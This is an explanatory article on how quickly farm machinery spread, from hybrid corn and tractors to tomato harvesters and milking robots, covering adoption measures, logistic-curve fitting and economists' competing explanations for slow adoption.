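# How quickly autonomous machinery spreads through farming, and what that predicts about AI

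## How the spread of a farm machine is measured

Agricultural mechanization is the use of machines to replace human and animal work on farms. It has gone on for over a century, from the first tractors and harvesters to milking robots and driverless tractors. Government and trade surveys record how fast many of these machines spread, so farming has an unusually long record of machines taking over physical work. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a new technique from its first users to the rest of an industry.

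The number of years a machine that replaces human work takes to reach most farms depends a good deal on what one counts, and careless counting can change the answer by decades. Anyone forecasting the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on the physical economy needs some version of this number. An office worker can start using a program the day she opens an account, but a machine that sprays or milks has to be built, sold to a buyer with the money, and kept running through a season. The economist Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, counts this spread among the sources of productivity growth, since an invention that few producers use does little for an economy's output.

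### Stages of automation

Tractors come in several degrees of automation. With guidance, satellite positioning shows the driver where to steer, at first through a lightbar, a strip of lamps in the cab. With autosteer, the tractor steers itself by satellite signal while a person sits in the cab. A driverless tractor has nobody in the cab, and it may be supervised, meaning that someone watches from a distance and can step in, or unsupervised. Lightbars came on sale in the mid-1990s and autosteer in the late 1990s, according to *Precision Agriculture in the Digital Era*, a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) report (McFadden, Njuki and Griffin, 2023).

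Labour savings rise unevenly across these levels of automation. Autosteer makes the day less tiring and the rows straighter, but the farmer still needs someone in the seat. A supervised driverless tractor frees that person to do other work nearby or to watch several machines at once, and only unsupervised operation eliminates those hours altogether. Widespread use of autosteer is therefore weak evidence that machines are replacing drivers. The reported adoption of "autonomous farming" can also vary widely depending on which technology is counted. In the *2025 Precision Agriculture Dealership Survey* (Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025), farm suppliers estimated that farmers in their areas used guidance or autosteer on 74 percent of acres. The estimate for driverless grain carts, which carry the crop away from the harvester, was 5 percent.

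Use of an earlier stage of a technology can also fall because a later one replaces it. In the same survey, which covers the dealers' own spraying and fertilizing machines, 24 percent of dealerships used manual guidance in 2000 and 79 percent did in 2009. By 2025 that share had fallen back to 24 percent, while 74 percent used autosteer. The manual guidance figures alone would suggest that farm businesses had tried the technology and given it up.

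### One machine, several adoption shares

An adoption share means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of, which is usually farms, acres, animals, output or new machines sold.

A milking robot is a stall in which a machine attaches the cups and milks a cow without a person. *Precision Dairy Farming, Robotic Milking, and Profitability in the United States* (McFadden and Raff, 2026) reports that 4 percent of US dairy farms used milking robots in 2021, and that those farms produced 6 percent of the country's milk. The share of milk is higher because farms with robots have larger herds than average. It counts all the milk from those farms, including any from cows milked another way. The gap is much wider for computerized milking systems, which collect data on each cow but automate only part of the job. Farms with these systems made up 13 percent of dairy farms and produced 45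 percent of the milk. Crop farming has the same pattern. McFadden and colleagues report that about 12 percent of US farms used satellite positioning in 2019, and that those farms held 40 percent of the farmland.

A technology's share of new sales is higher than all these measures. Nearly every new combine now comes standard with a yield monitor, which displays the size of the harvest as the combine moves through the field. Yet dealers in the survey by Erickson and Lowenberg-DeBoer estimated that farmers used one on only two-thirds of cropland, presumably because old combines stay in use for years. The gap between availability and use is wider still. Among dealers who spread fertilizer for customers, 84 percent offered variable-rate application, which varies the dose within a field, but farmers used it on 43 percent of acres.

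The share of acres or output is a better measure of how much work machines have taken over than the share of farms, which is better for judging how many owners have decided to buy. Comparing how quickly an old machine and a new one spread is misleading if the forecaster uses a different kind of share for each.

### The logistic curve

Plotted against time, most adoption records make a stretched S: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the buyers run out. The usual formula for that shape is the logistic curve:

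share = ceiling / (1 + e^(−(a + b × t)))

Here t is time in years. The ceiling is the adoption share at which the technology levels off, often well below 100 percent. The constant a slides the whole curve earlier or later, and b is the growth rate of adoption. The yearly gain at any moment is b × share × (1 − share / ceiling), which is largest when the share stands at half the ceiling. Rearranging the formula turns the S into a straight line:

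ln(share / (ceiling − share)) = a + b × t

The left side rises by b every year, so this one number sets the speed. A more intuitive version of it is the 10-to-90 time, the years a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. At 10 percent of the ceiling, share / (ceiling − share) equals 1/9; at 90 percent it equals 9. The left side has to climb from −ln 9 to ln 9, at b a year:

10-to-90 time = 2 ln 9 / b ≈ 4.39 / b

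A hypothetical weeding robot eventually reaches 60 percent of vegetable farms, with a growth rate of 0.25 a year. Its 10-to-90 time is 4.39 / 0.25, or 17.6 years, during which it goes from 6 percent of farms to 54 percent. It is on about 17 percent of farms five years after the 6 percent mark, about 35 percent after ten years and about 50 percent after fifteen. At its fastest, it gains 3.75 percentage points a year.

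Early data can give a fairly accurate growth rate while leaving the ceiling very uncertain. Suppose a forecaster has only the early figures, 6 percent and then 17 percent five years later, and assumes that every farm will eventually buy the robot. A curve with a ceiling of 100 percent passes through both points with a growth rate of 0.23, close to the true rate. But it predicts that about two-thirds of farms will have the robot at year fifteen, when the true figure is half, and about 95 percent at year twenty-five, when the true figure is 59 percent.

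### Where the method comes from: hybrid corn

*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), the founding study in this field, set out to explain why farmers in Iowa switched to hybrid corn earlier and faster than farmers in Alabama. Hybrid corn, the offspring of crosses between inbred lines, yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than the ordinary varieties that American farmers planted before the 1930s.

He took the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed each year and fitted a separate logistic curve to each of 31 states and to 132 smaller districts within them. He plotted the data on special graph paper, tried different ceilings until the points fell roughly on a straight line, and then fitted the line by least squares. He excluded observations below 5 percent and above 95 percent of the ceiling, where small errors in the data distort the fit most. He summarized each curve by a start date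 (the year an area reached 10 percent of its ceiling), a growth rate and a ceiling. Six of the states show the range of results, with 10-to-90 times calculated from his growth rates.

| State | Reached 10% of ceiling | Growth rate per year | 10-to-90 time | Ceiling (share of corn acres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 years | 100% |
| Illinois | 1936 | 0.79 | 5.6 years | 100% |
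| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 10.2 years | 65% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 9.8 years | 94% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 0.34 | 12.9 years | 80% |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 8.6 years | 80% |

The curves fitted extremely well, though Griliches advised treating the fit statistics with caution because they didn't account for the extreme values he had dropped. The study became famous for his next step, which was to try to explain all three numbers by profit.

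Start dates depended mostly on the sellers. Breeders had to develop hybrids region by region to suit the local climate; Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". Seed companies went first to places where corn covered much of the farmland and a salesman could sell a lot at each stop. When Griliches grouped districts by the year they started, the density of the corn market had a correlation of −0.82 with the start date, so denser markets started earlier. This is the weakest part of the argument, because density falls fairly steadily with distance from Iowa, and seed that spread only from neighbour to neighbour would produce much the same pattern. Griliches reasonably replied that the breakthroughs happened on the East Coast, around Connecticut and New York, but the commercial business took off in the Corn Belt, where the customers were.

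Growth rates depended on how much farmers stood to gain. If hybrids add about a fifth to any yield, they add more bushels where yields are already high, and more dollars on a farm with more corn. The yield before hybrids and the corn acres per farm accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in growth rates among states and, on a logistic scale, about 70 percent of the variation in state ceilings. Switching was profitable for every farmer on good corn land but only for some on dry or poor land, where the rest had good reason to keep their old seed.

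Sociologists of the time put more weight on farmers' education and social standing. Griliches added an index of living standards to his regressions and found no significant effect, but he admitted that poor people and poor corn land were so often found together in the United States that their effects were hard to separate. His best counterexample was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where he argued that adoption was slow for reasons other than poverty.

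The speed at which hybrid corn spread probably does not carry over to machines. Hybrid seed was cheap, and estimates for Kansas put the return at 300 to 1,000 percent of the extra cost of the seed. A farmer could also try it on a corner of one field, whereas a tractor has to be bought whole. Griliches warned against applying his numbers to other inventions, especially ones that need a large investment. The S-shaped curve carries over better. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) showed that combines, corn pickers, balers and forage harvesters followed similar curves on American farms. Stokey summarizes a 1961 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, all but one of them heavy equipment. They took between 0.9 and 15 years to reach half the firms, with an average of 7.8. Profitability again explained much of the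 difference, together with the price of the equipment relative to the size of the firms buying it.

The corn data complicate later comparisons in two ways. First, adoption looks slower across a large area than within its parts. Missouri as a whole had a growth rate of 0.57, but its three northern districts had rates between 1.15 and 1.19, about twice as high. The state figure combines places that started at different times, and national figures for machines must do the same. Second, the ceiling on adoption can change. The 1957 fits put it at 53 percent in Louisiana and 60 percent in Mississippi. Three years later Griliches expected the South to settle at roughly 70 to 80 percent, and he noted that better hybrids or better markets for corn could shift a ceiling again. Looking back later, he named the hybrids' rising quality and falling price as major driving forces of the spread, but a plain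 logistic curve has no term for either.

### The data and their weaknesses

Griliches had a figure for every state in every year. Nobody has that for modern farm automation.

The main American source is the Agricultural Resource Management Survey (ARMS), which USDA runs every year. For crops, interviewers visit farms and ask about one randomly chosen field on each. This produces good data, but USDA covers any given crop only every four to six years. When McFadden and colleagues wrote in 2023, the newest figures were from 2016 for corn, 2018 for soybeans and 2013 for rice. USDA had no national adoption data for fruit and vegetables.

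USDA surveys dairy farms every four to ten years and has asked them about milking robots only since 2016. The estimated share of farms with robots rose from 1 percent in 2016 to 4 percent in 2021, but the standard errors are so large that McFadden and Raff could not statistically distinguish the change from zero. Their 2021 sample held 828 farms, so the 4 percent estimate rests on roughly 33 farms with robots, though the actual count differs because USDA weights its sample. Even with no sampling error, rounding to whole percentages would leave the growth rate anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.45. Griliches would have discarded both observations if the ceiling is anywhere near 100 percent.

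The survey of dealers fills some of the gaps, because it covers newer machines that USDA does not ask about. The trade magazine CropLife and Purdue University have run it at least every other year since 1996. The organizers email a questionnaire to part of the magazine's mailing list, and the published results rest on 93 suppliers of field-crop farms in 2025 and 96 in 2026, mostly in the Midwest. These dealers estimate what farmers around them do. CropLife's *Precision Ag's Changing Landscape* (2026) cautions that a change of a few points may not be a trend, because different dealers answer each year. The estimates for guidance and autosteer went from 66 percent of acres in 2020 to 76 percent in 2021, 69 percent in 2022 and 77 percent in 2023. The drop in 2022 was an error in the estimates, not a real decline in use. An error of that size matters little for a technology used on three-quarters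 of acres, but it could exceed the entire figure for one used on 5 percent.

Manufacturers' sales records would settle many of these doubts, but manufacturers rarely publish unit counts, and national surveys of large manufacturers do not usually ask about precision equipment. The sales figures that do become public come from occasional remarks by dealers. In Precision Farming Dealer's *Dealers Report Improved Precision Sales and Service Numbers in 2025*, one dealer mentions having sold two driverless grain-cart kits that year.

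## 1910 to 1970: tractors, milking machines and mechanical harvesters

The spread of tractors is much better documented than that of milking robots, because the US Census of Agriculture regularly asked farms whether they had a tractor. The share that did was 3.6 percent in 1920, passed half only around 1951, and was still 81 percent in 1969. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) compared the census figures with those for horses and mules, which did most of the pulling on farms before tractors, and estimated how much of the country's farm horsepower came from tractors and how much from animals.

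| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm horsepower | Farms with a tractor, plains and upper Midwest | Farms with a tractor, four southern states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | about 93% | 11% | 8.4% | 0.5% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 79.9% | 40% | 26.5% | 2.1% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 71.5% | 65% | 44.7% | 3.6% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 54.0% | 88% | 71.8% | 18.8% |
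| 1959 | 72.3% | 30.6% | 97% (1960) | 88.0% | 47.2% |
| 1969 | 80.8% | 20.0% | no estimate | 88.0% | 70.7% |

The southern states are Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, and the 1920 figure for animals is an extrapolation.

If the ceiling is 100 percent of farms, the national figures for 1920 and 1959 imply that tractor adoption grew at a rate of about 0.11 a year and took 40 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling. A ceiling of 85 percent, which fits the flattening of the 1960s better, shortens that time to 35 years. Hybrid corn took 4.3 years in Iowa. Part of the difference is that the tractor figure is national, and both tractors and hybrid corn spread more slowly nationally than in some regions. In the four southern states, the share of farms with tractors rose from 8 percent in 1945 to 71 percent in 1969.

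Whether the tractor had finished spreading by 1960 depends on the measure. It supplied 97 percent of the horsepower but was on fewer than three-quarters of farms. Tractors reached half of horsepower around 1934 and half of farms around 1951. They were well past half of new purchases by the mid-1920s, when horses made up only 15 to 30 percent of the power capacity that farmers added each year, except in the worst of the Depression. A forecaster who looked at purchases in 1925 would have concluded that tractors had nearly won out over horses, even though only 7 percent of farms had one.

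Horses last a long time, which accounts for much of the gap. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and fell to about 3 million by 1960, while the number of tractors rose to about 1 million in 1929 and over 4.5 million in 1960. In 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still kept work animals as well. A quarter of all farms had neither a tractor nor work animals, and many of those probably hired a neighbour with a tractor. Tractors also added more pulling power than was lost with the horses, and the total on farms rose more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960, while the area of harvested cropland stayed roughly the same.

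The labour savings also came late. USDA estimated that tractors saved 1.7 billion hours of work in 1944 compared with 1917–21, about 8 percent of all the labour farming needed. Nearly half of the saving was time no longer spent looking after animals. On cautious assumptions, Olmstead and Rhode estimated that the annual saving had reached 3.4 billion hours by 1960, equal to 1.7 million workers, or 24 percent of farm employment that year. So about half of the saving came after 1944, more than 25 years after Henry Ford began mass-producing tractors.

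### Were farmers too slow?

The price of tractors does not explain the delay. In real terms it fell steeply in the 1910s and early 1920s and changed much less after that, so a farmer with good reason to buy in 1945 seemingly had nearly as good a reason in 1925. Economic historians have estimated the threshold size, the smallest farm on which a tractor paid for itself, and found many larger farms without one. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) reviews the best-known case, in which the historian Sally Clarke put the threshold at 100 acres for the corn belt in 1929 and found that only about half of the farms above that size owned a tractor. She blamed a shortage of credit.

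Gross doubts that, with good reason. Farmers in North and South Dakota were among the first to buy tractors, even though wheat prices had collapsed and lenders were foreclosing on farms there at very high rates. Around 1930, about 80 percent of Midwestern farms had a car, while 25 percent had a tractor. Farmers who could pay for a car could presumably have paid for a tractor if they had wanted one as much.

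Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), argue that farmers weren't slow at all. Their model has no frictions, the economic term for obstacles to profitable changes, such as a lack of credit or information. Farmers rent tractors, horses, land and labour by the year in perfect markets and choose the most profitable mix. Farm size makes no difference, because anyone can in effect rent a tenth of a tractor.

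A farmer in this model cares about the yearly cost of a machine, not its sticker price. Suppose something durable costs p this year and p′ next year, wears out at a rate d, and the interest rate is r. Leaving aside fuel and repairs, a year's use costs:

rental = p − (1 − d) × p′ / (1 + r)

Take an imaginary $1,000 tractor, with 10 percent wear and 5 percent interest. If prices stay the same, a year's use costs $143. If an equally good new tractor will be 5 percent cheaper next year, it costs $186, because the owner is holding a machine that loses value faster. Rapid progress in tractors was therefore a sound reason to put off buying one. (The paper's formula for tractors is longer, because it also tracks quality and running costs.)

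Manuelli and Seshadri's model takes as given the actual prices of tractors, horses and crops from 1910 to 1960, along with wages, interest rates, running costs and rates of wear. It also takes as given the quality of tractors, which they estimate from the prices and specifications of almost every model made between 1919 and 1955. The average tractor's quality more than doubled over roughly that period, while its real price rose only modestly. From these inputs, the model calculates how many tractors, horses and workers farmers would want each year, and what land would cost.

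Wages affected the switch to tractors because horses need so much labour. Real farm wages hardly moved from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half in the next four years, and doubled during the 1940s. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate it at 5.5 between tractor work and horse work, 1.7 between tractors and labour, and 1.1 between horses and labour. When wages rise, a farmer with horses can do little to save labour except switch to a tractor, which is easy to do, but farmers had less reason to switch while wages were low.

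The model closely reproduces the number of tractors, including the S-shaped curve of their spread. It does worse on horses, which disappear much faster after 1940 in the model than they did on real farms. Its correlation with the data is 0.73 for farm employment and 0.67 for land prices.

That fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the authors chose some of the model's parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses, relative to output, in 1910 and 1960. Only the path between those years is a test. They also adjusted general farm productivity every year to match actual total output, and smoothed prices over five years. They say the smoothing partly stands in for the adjustment costs that the model leaves out, which are a kind of friction. Still, the path could have fit less well, and the paper makes a good case that slow adoption is not in itself evidence that farmers were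 making a mistake.

It is less clear that wages were the main cause. The paper's abstract ranks them above tractor quality, but its experiments seem to show that quality mattered more. The model produces about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s when wages are held at their 1910 level, but far too few in every decade when quality is held at its 1910 level.

### A tractor that could not work in corn

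Gross's own explanation is that for years nobody sold a tractor that a corn farmer could use for most of his work. Ford's Fordson, released in 1917, had about three-quarters of the American market in the early 1920s. It was low and had its wheels at a fixed width, so it could pull a plough over bare ground or a harvester through wheat, but it would have wrecked half-grown corn if driven between the rows. According to a 1922 study that Gross cites, tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations for common grains but only 38 percent of those for row crops.

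According to the same study, a corn farmer could run his entire farm with five or six horses. Even with a tractor, he would have needed four to six of them to care for the corn, because the tractor could not do that work. He would have had to pay for the tractor and still keep nearly all his horses, so even a large price cut would not have persuaded him to buy one.

International Harvester, the farm-equipment maker, solved the problem with the Farmall, which went into commercial production in 1925. It stood high off the ground, its wheels could be set to the width of the rows, and a shaft from the engine could drive other machines. The company's executives had voted in 1921 to stop funding the project, but it survived on special money the company's president had set aside. Ford had no such project. Fixed-wheel designs made up 96 percent of the tractors that the four main manufacturers built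 from 1917 to 1928, but general-purpose designs like the Farmall made up more than 85 percent of those they built from 1933 to 1940.

If this account is right, farmers in wheat country should have bought tractors before farmers in corn country. Gross checks this in 1,033 Midwestern counties. He compares the change in each county's adoption share with the percentage of its farmland in wheat or corn in 1925, before farmers could have changed their crops to suit the new tractor. Between 1925 and 1930, each extra percentage point of farmland in wheat went with an extra 0.4 points of tractor adoption, and corn made no difference. In the 1930s the pattern reversed, and by 1940 corn counties had caught up.

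Wheat and corn farms differed in size and in other ways, so Gross controls for size, the use of horses and hired labour, mortgage debt, distance from dealers' depots and, for the 1930s, New Deal spending. The gap between wheat and corn remains. The 1940 census, which recorded the age of each farm's newest tractor, provides an independent check. That tractor tended to date from before 1930 in wheat counties and from after 1935 in corn counties. In 1940, 55 percent of farms in Iowa had a tractor, but at most 10 percent had a mechanical corn picker, which needed a tractor to run it. This is evidence against the explanation that corn farmers delayed buying tractors because they were waiting for the picker.

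The missing design explains only part of the forty years that tractors took to spread. Gross estimates that if corn counties had kept pace with wheat counties, the share of Midwestern farms with a tractor in 1930 would have been 6.6 percentage points higher than the actual 25.6%, but the share in 1940 would have been about the same. The missing design delayed adoption in the corn belt by roughly a decade, and tractors continued to spread nationally for decades after that.

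### Farm size and the price of horses

Olmstead and Rhode object instead that threshold studies treat farm size as fixed, even though farmers who bought tractors often took on more land to make use of them. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of the owners who found their tractor profitable had expanded, by 120 acres on average. In the Dakotas, 44 percent of buyers had expanded, by an average of 139 acres. A farmer with little land could also plough for his neighbours for a fee. Between 1915 and 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some work of this kind.

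Olmstead and Rhode measure both effects at once by estimating two equations together, one for cropland per farm and one for tractor adoption, using data on 48 states in eight census years. For each equation, they need a variable that affects its own outcome directly and the other only indirectly. For farm size they use land rents relative to wages and the date when settlers arrived. For adoption they use the cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages. They describe these choices as a matter of judgement. They estimate that 10 percent more cropland per farm raises the odds that a farm has a tractor by about 8 percent, and that 10 percent higher odds raise cropland per farm by about 2.4 percent.

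Neither effect explains much of the spread of the tractor. Olmstead and Rhode measure adoption by the logarithm of the odds, which follows a straight line over time if adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. Larger farms account for about 8 percent of the rise in this measure from 1920 to 1960, and cheaper tractors and fuel, relative to wages, account for another 22 percent. The remaining 70 percent or so is in the year effects, which include anything that changed across the whole country from one census to the next. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this mostly to better tractors and the spread of information. That is plausible, but the year effects don't separate those causes from other nationwide changes.

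Horses also became cheaper as the tractor spread. Manufacturers stop making a product when it loses its market, but the horses already on farms could only fall in price. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half of its 1915 value in real terms. Feed became cheaper too, because land that had fed horses now grew other things. Breeders anticipated the decline and cut back so sharply that the average age of horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. Even so, a cheap old horse gave a farmer a reason to wait before buying a tractor. This mattered most in the South. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi the price of horses halved between 1920 and 1925, when only 1.3 percent of farms there had a tractor. Some of the competing horses came from California, where dealers for the tractor maker Caterpillar took them in part exchange and shipped them south by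 rail or road.

### Where the explanations conflict

Manuelli and Seshadri disagree with Olmstead and Rhode about whether cheaper horses slowed the spread of tractors. When Manuelli and Seshadri hold the price of horses at its 1910 level, the number of tractors in their model hardly changes, because buying a horse cost far less than the feed and labour needed to work with it. This is a fair reply for the country as a whole, but half of Olmstead and Rhode's argument was about cheaper feed, which holding the horse price fixed does not test. A national model also can't show whether cheap horses slowed adoption in the South in particular.

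Manuelli and Seshadri also disagree with Olmstead and Rhode about farm size. Size can't affect tractor adoption in Manuelli and Seshadri's model, because any farmer can rent part of a tractor, but it does in Olmstead and Rhode's estimates. Farmers could hire someone to plough for them, which suggests that assuming perfect rental was not absurd. Farm size also explains only 8 percent of the rise in tractor use, so Manuelli and Seshadri lose little by leaving it out.

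Gross objects that they reduce quality to a single number that is the same everywhere. A 1925 tractor worked well in Kansas but was close to useless for most of the work on an Iowa corn farm, and an average of the two describes neither place. This is the most serious of the three objections because it changes what a forecaster should look at. A forecaster using a single national number would watch the price of the machine and the wage, whereas Gross would have them ask which farm jobs the machine still cannot do.

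The three accounts are mostly compatible, though. All of them give a large role to improvements in the tractor, and none depends on farmers having been backward. "Frictionless" in Manuelli and Seshadri's title describes only the farmer's decision, given the tractors on sale. They say they do not try to explain why better tractors took so long to appear. Gross finds his delay at that stage, when the manufacturer's management nearly cancelled the Farmall. The timing also suggests that the explanations matter most in different periods. Wheat farms bought first, in the 1920s, and corn farms followed once they had a suitable machine. In the 1940s wages doubled and the war drew workers off the land, and adoption sped up nearly everywhere, including in dairy counties, where the tractor was no longer changing much.

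### The milking machine and the cotton picker

Around 1940, people still milked about 90 percent of American cows by hand. By 1950 the figure was about half. With a ceiling of 100 percent, that is a growth rate of 0.22 a year and a 10-to-90 time of 20 years, about twice the speed of the tractor over the same decade. (The comparison is rough, since it rests on two points and sets cows against farms.)

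A milking machine draws milk by vacuum, but a person still attaches the cups to each cow, a job that milking robots later took over. The vacuum pump needs a motor, and most American farms had no mains electricity until the 1940s. The lack of electricity probably explains why milking machines spread late better than anything about the machine itself, which had been on sale for decades. Once a farm had power, a milking machine saved work twice a day all year, which was worth a good deal at 1940s wages.

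Cotton took longer to mechanize. Early machines could not pick it well, because the bolls on a plant ripen at different times and the fibre is easy to spoil. The economist Warren Whatley, whose work Gross summarizes, showed how the lack of a good picking machine kept machines out of all the other jobs in cotton growing. Picking took many workers for a few weeks, and in most of the South, landowners secured them by signing up tenants and sharecroppers for the whole year. Since those workers were there anyway, a tractor for ploughing and weeding saved little, and a landowner who sent some of them away in spring risked having too few pickers in autumn.

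Texas and Oklahoma also grew a lot of cotton, but migrant workers came there for the harvest, so farmers could use tractors for work before the harvest without losing the people who picked the crop. During the 1930s, tractor adoption in these two states rose to a level similar to that in much of the rest of the country. Since the same tractors were on sale in Mississippi, the difference in adoption must lie mainly in how farms hired labour. Whatley suspected that hiring practices also delayed the mechanical cotton picker, because plantation owners with a secure supply of labour gave inventors little encouragement.

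Mechanical cotton pickers spread faster than the tractor had, once practical models went on sale in the 1940s. Machines harvested less than a tenth of American cotton around 1950, roughly half in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970, so the rise from 10 to 90 percent took about 15 years.

### The tomato harvester and the end of the Bracero programme

California's tomato harvester spread the fastest of all. Machines picked roughly 4 percent of the state's processing tomatoes (the kind that go into ketchup and cans) in 1964, about a quarter in 1965, two-thirds in 1966, four-fifths in 1967 and 95 percent in 1968. The share rose from 10 to 90 percent in about three years, faster than hybrid corn in Iowa, even though the harvester was a large machine and hybrid corn came in a bag of seed.

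The growers lost their workers when the Johnson administration ended the Bracero programme on 31 December 1964. Under the programme, a series of agreements between the United States and Mexico that began in 1942, Mexican labourers came to American farms on contracts of six weeks to six months. At its height it brought almost half a million a year. The Kennedy administration had already made them much more expensive to hire in 1962. Both administrations expected American farm workers to get more jobs and better pay.

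Growers could respond so quickly because the slow work of developing the harvester and a tomato to suit it was already done. The harvester cuts the whole plant and shakes off the fruit in a single pass, so the tomatoes have to ripen together, come off the vine easily and survive the handling. Ordinary varieties did none of this. Plant breeders at the University of California began work on a suitable tomato in the 1940s, and engineers at the same university developed the machine alongside it. By the early 1960s growers could buy both. The harvester roughly doubled the amount each worker could bring in, yet few growers wanted one while they could still hire braceros. The whole process, from the start of breeding to widespread use, took over twenty years, but an adoption curve covers only the last few.

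The canneries had to be willing as well. The Center for Immigration Studies' *Farm Labor Shortages* points out that packers and processors usually set up their plants for either hand-picked or machine-picked crops, so one farmer can hardly mechanize alone. The centre campaigns for lower immigration and has an interest in showing that farms can manage without migrants, but this point makes mechanization look harder. This dependence on processors also helps explain why growers mechanized together once they started. Bruised tomatoes still made good ketchup, but the machines were too rough for tomatoes sold fresh.

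Public money paid for much of this preparation. Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* reports that the University of California was sued in 1979 on the grounds that its harvester had put people out of work and helped only large producers. The net effect on jobs is unknown, because cheaper tomatoes also created more work in the processing plants.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether the end of the programme did what its opponents had promised. Nobody had compiled the number of braceros by state, so they collected it from government archives. They then compared states that had depended heavily on braceros with states that had not, before and after the end of 1964:

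outcome = state effect + period effect + γ × (after 1964) × (Mexican share of seasonal farm workers in 1955)

The state effect controls for lasting differences between states, and the period effect controls for national trends. γ measures the extra change in a state that lost more of its workers. Standard estimates imply that, in a state where braceros were 30 percent of the workforce, wages would have risen by about 12 percent if farmers had kept their methods and equipment unchanged, and by about 3 percent if they had added more of the same kind of equipment.

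Clemens and colleagues can rule out both. Their estimates of the effect on wages and employment of American seasonal workers are slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. NBER's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers*, a summary of the study, reports that real farm wages rose about 14 percent between 1964 and 1969 in states that had used braceros, whether many or few, and about 21 percent in states that had used none.

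Unauthorized migrants could have taken the braceros' places, which would also have kept wages down. There is little sign that they did. Officials registered over 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 as having gone home, and border arrests did not jump in the following years. The employment result is a little weaker than the wage result because trends in the full set of states already differed before 1964, but it holds among the states that had braceros.

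Their explanation is that machines and hand-picking were already close competitors. As long as some growers use each method, a rise in wages pushes more of them to the machine, which frees workers until the wage drops back. Losing workers therefore changes how many growers use the machine but not how much workers are paid. The tomato harvester fits this explanation well, since California growers adopted it at once and growers in Ohio, where the programme's end took away no workers, did not. A comparison of two states is thin evidence, and the authors call their evidence on this part suggestive. They also note that members of Congress from the states that relied most on braceros supported the programme to the end, which is evidence against the idea that growers let it die because they no longer needed it.

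In 1965, growers of most other bracero crops, including asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers, citrus and melons, had no comparable harvester. Clemens and colleagues tracked output of six such crops. In the states that had lost the most workers, output of five of them fell sharply and stayed low, while output of tomatoes and cotton dipped only briefly and modestly. Harvesters spread throughout California's tomato fields within four years, but growers who had no such machine responded to the same labour shortage by planting less.

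## 1992 to 2026: milking robots

Milking robots, on sale since 1992, do the work that earlier milking machines left to people two or three times a day, every day of the year. They are among the few farm machines that can bring in a whole harvest with nobody present, and they have been sold for long enough to show how quickly farmers adopt them. Adoption has been slow even in the Netherlands, where companies unveiled the first models. Only about a third of dairy farms there have a milking robot.

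### How the robot works and what it costs

Nearly all milking robots are stalls, or "boxes", that hold one cow at a time. The cow usually walks in when she chooses. In McFadden and Raff's description, a sensor in her collar identifies her, and the gate opens only if she is due for milking. Inside, she gets concentrated feed, which is her main reason for coming, while the machine cleans her teats. The cleaning also prompts her body to release milk. Lasers, ultrasound or cameras locate the teats in three dimensions, and a robotic arm attaches the four cups one after another. Sensors measure the milk from each quarter of the udder, including its temperature and how well it conducts electricity, which can reveal an infection. The cups then come off, the machine disinfects the teats with iodine, and a gate sends the cow back to the herd or, if she needs attention, to a separate pen.

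One milking robot can serve roughly 50 to 75 cows. *Puzzelen met melkrobots in bestaande stallen*, a 2025 article in the cattle magazine Veeteelt, describes a Flemish farmer, Bart Jochems, who milks 280 cows with four robots. His cows average three milkings a day, so each robot does about 210, or one every seven minutes, day and night.

In the United States, a milking robot cost $150,000 to $200,000 in the years McFadden and Raff studied, plus $20,000 to $25,000 a year in maintenance. Over fifteen years, maintenance costs more than the robot itself. If the robot lasts that long, the interest rate is 5 percent, and 60 cows use it, each giving 214 hundredweight of milk a year (a hundredweight is 100 pounds, or about 45 kilograms), the robot and its maintenance cost $2.70 to $3.45 per hundredweight. That is 11 to 15 percent of the $23.65 that a hundredweight of milk sold for.

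### Rebuilding the barn

Most dairy barns have a parlour, a separate area where workers milk groups of cows at fixed times. With a robot, cows have to reach the machine one by one at all hours, and many barns have no good place for it. Advisers interviewed by Veeteelt say the old parlour is the cheapest spot, but it is often cramped, badly ventilated and against an outside wall. One adviser wants at least four metres of open floor between the robot and the first beds, because low-ranking cows have trouble getting to the robot in a tight space. Another recommends walkways 3 to 4.5 metres wide and a separate area with room for 7 to 12 percent of the herd. Solid floors with manure scrapers also rule out some positions.

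Jochems wanted two robots in each of his two barns. The older barn was too small, so he put all four in the newer one, where the parlour had been, and the cows from the older barn walk over to be milked. An extension would also have solved the problem, but Flanders has stopped issuing the permits that most farmers would need to build one.

Feeding may have to change too. Farms with more than 200 cows often give the whole herd a single mixed ration, and a cow that can get all her feed at the fence has little reason to visit a robot. The farmer can give more of the feed at the robot, which may cost more, or install gates that make cows pass through the robot before they eat, which takes more space and fencing. A manager at DeLaval, one of the two largest manufacturers, estimates that about 80 percent of farms with robots let the cows walk freely, without such gates.

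American data are consistent with this. The newest barn was 9 years old on average on farms with robots and 17 years old on other farms, though some farmers presumably built the barn for the robot.

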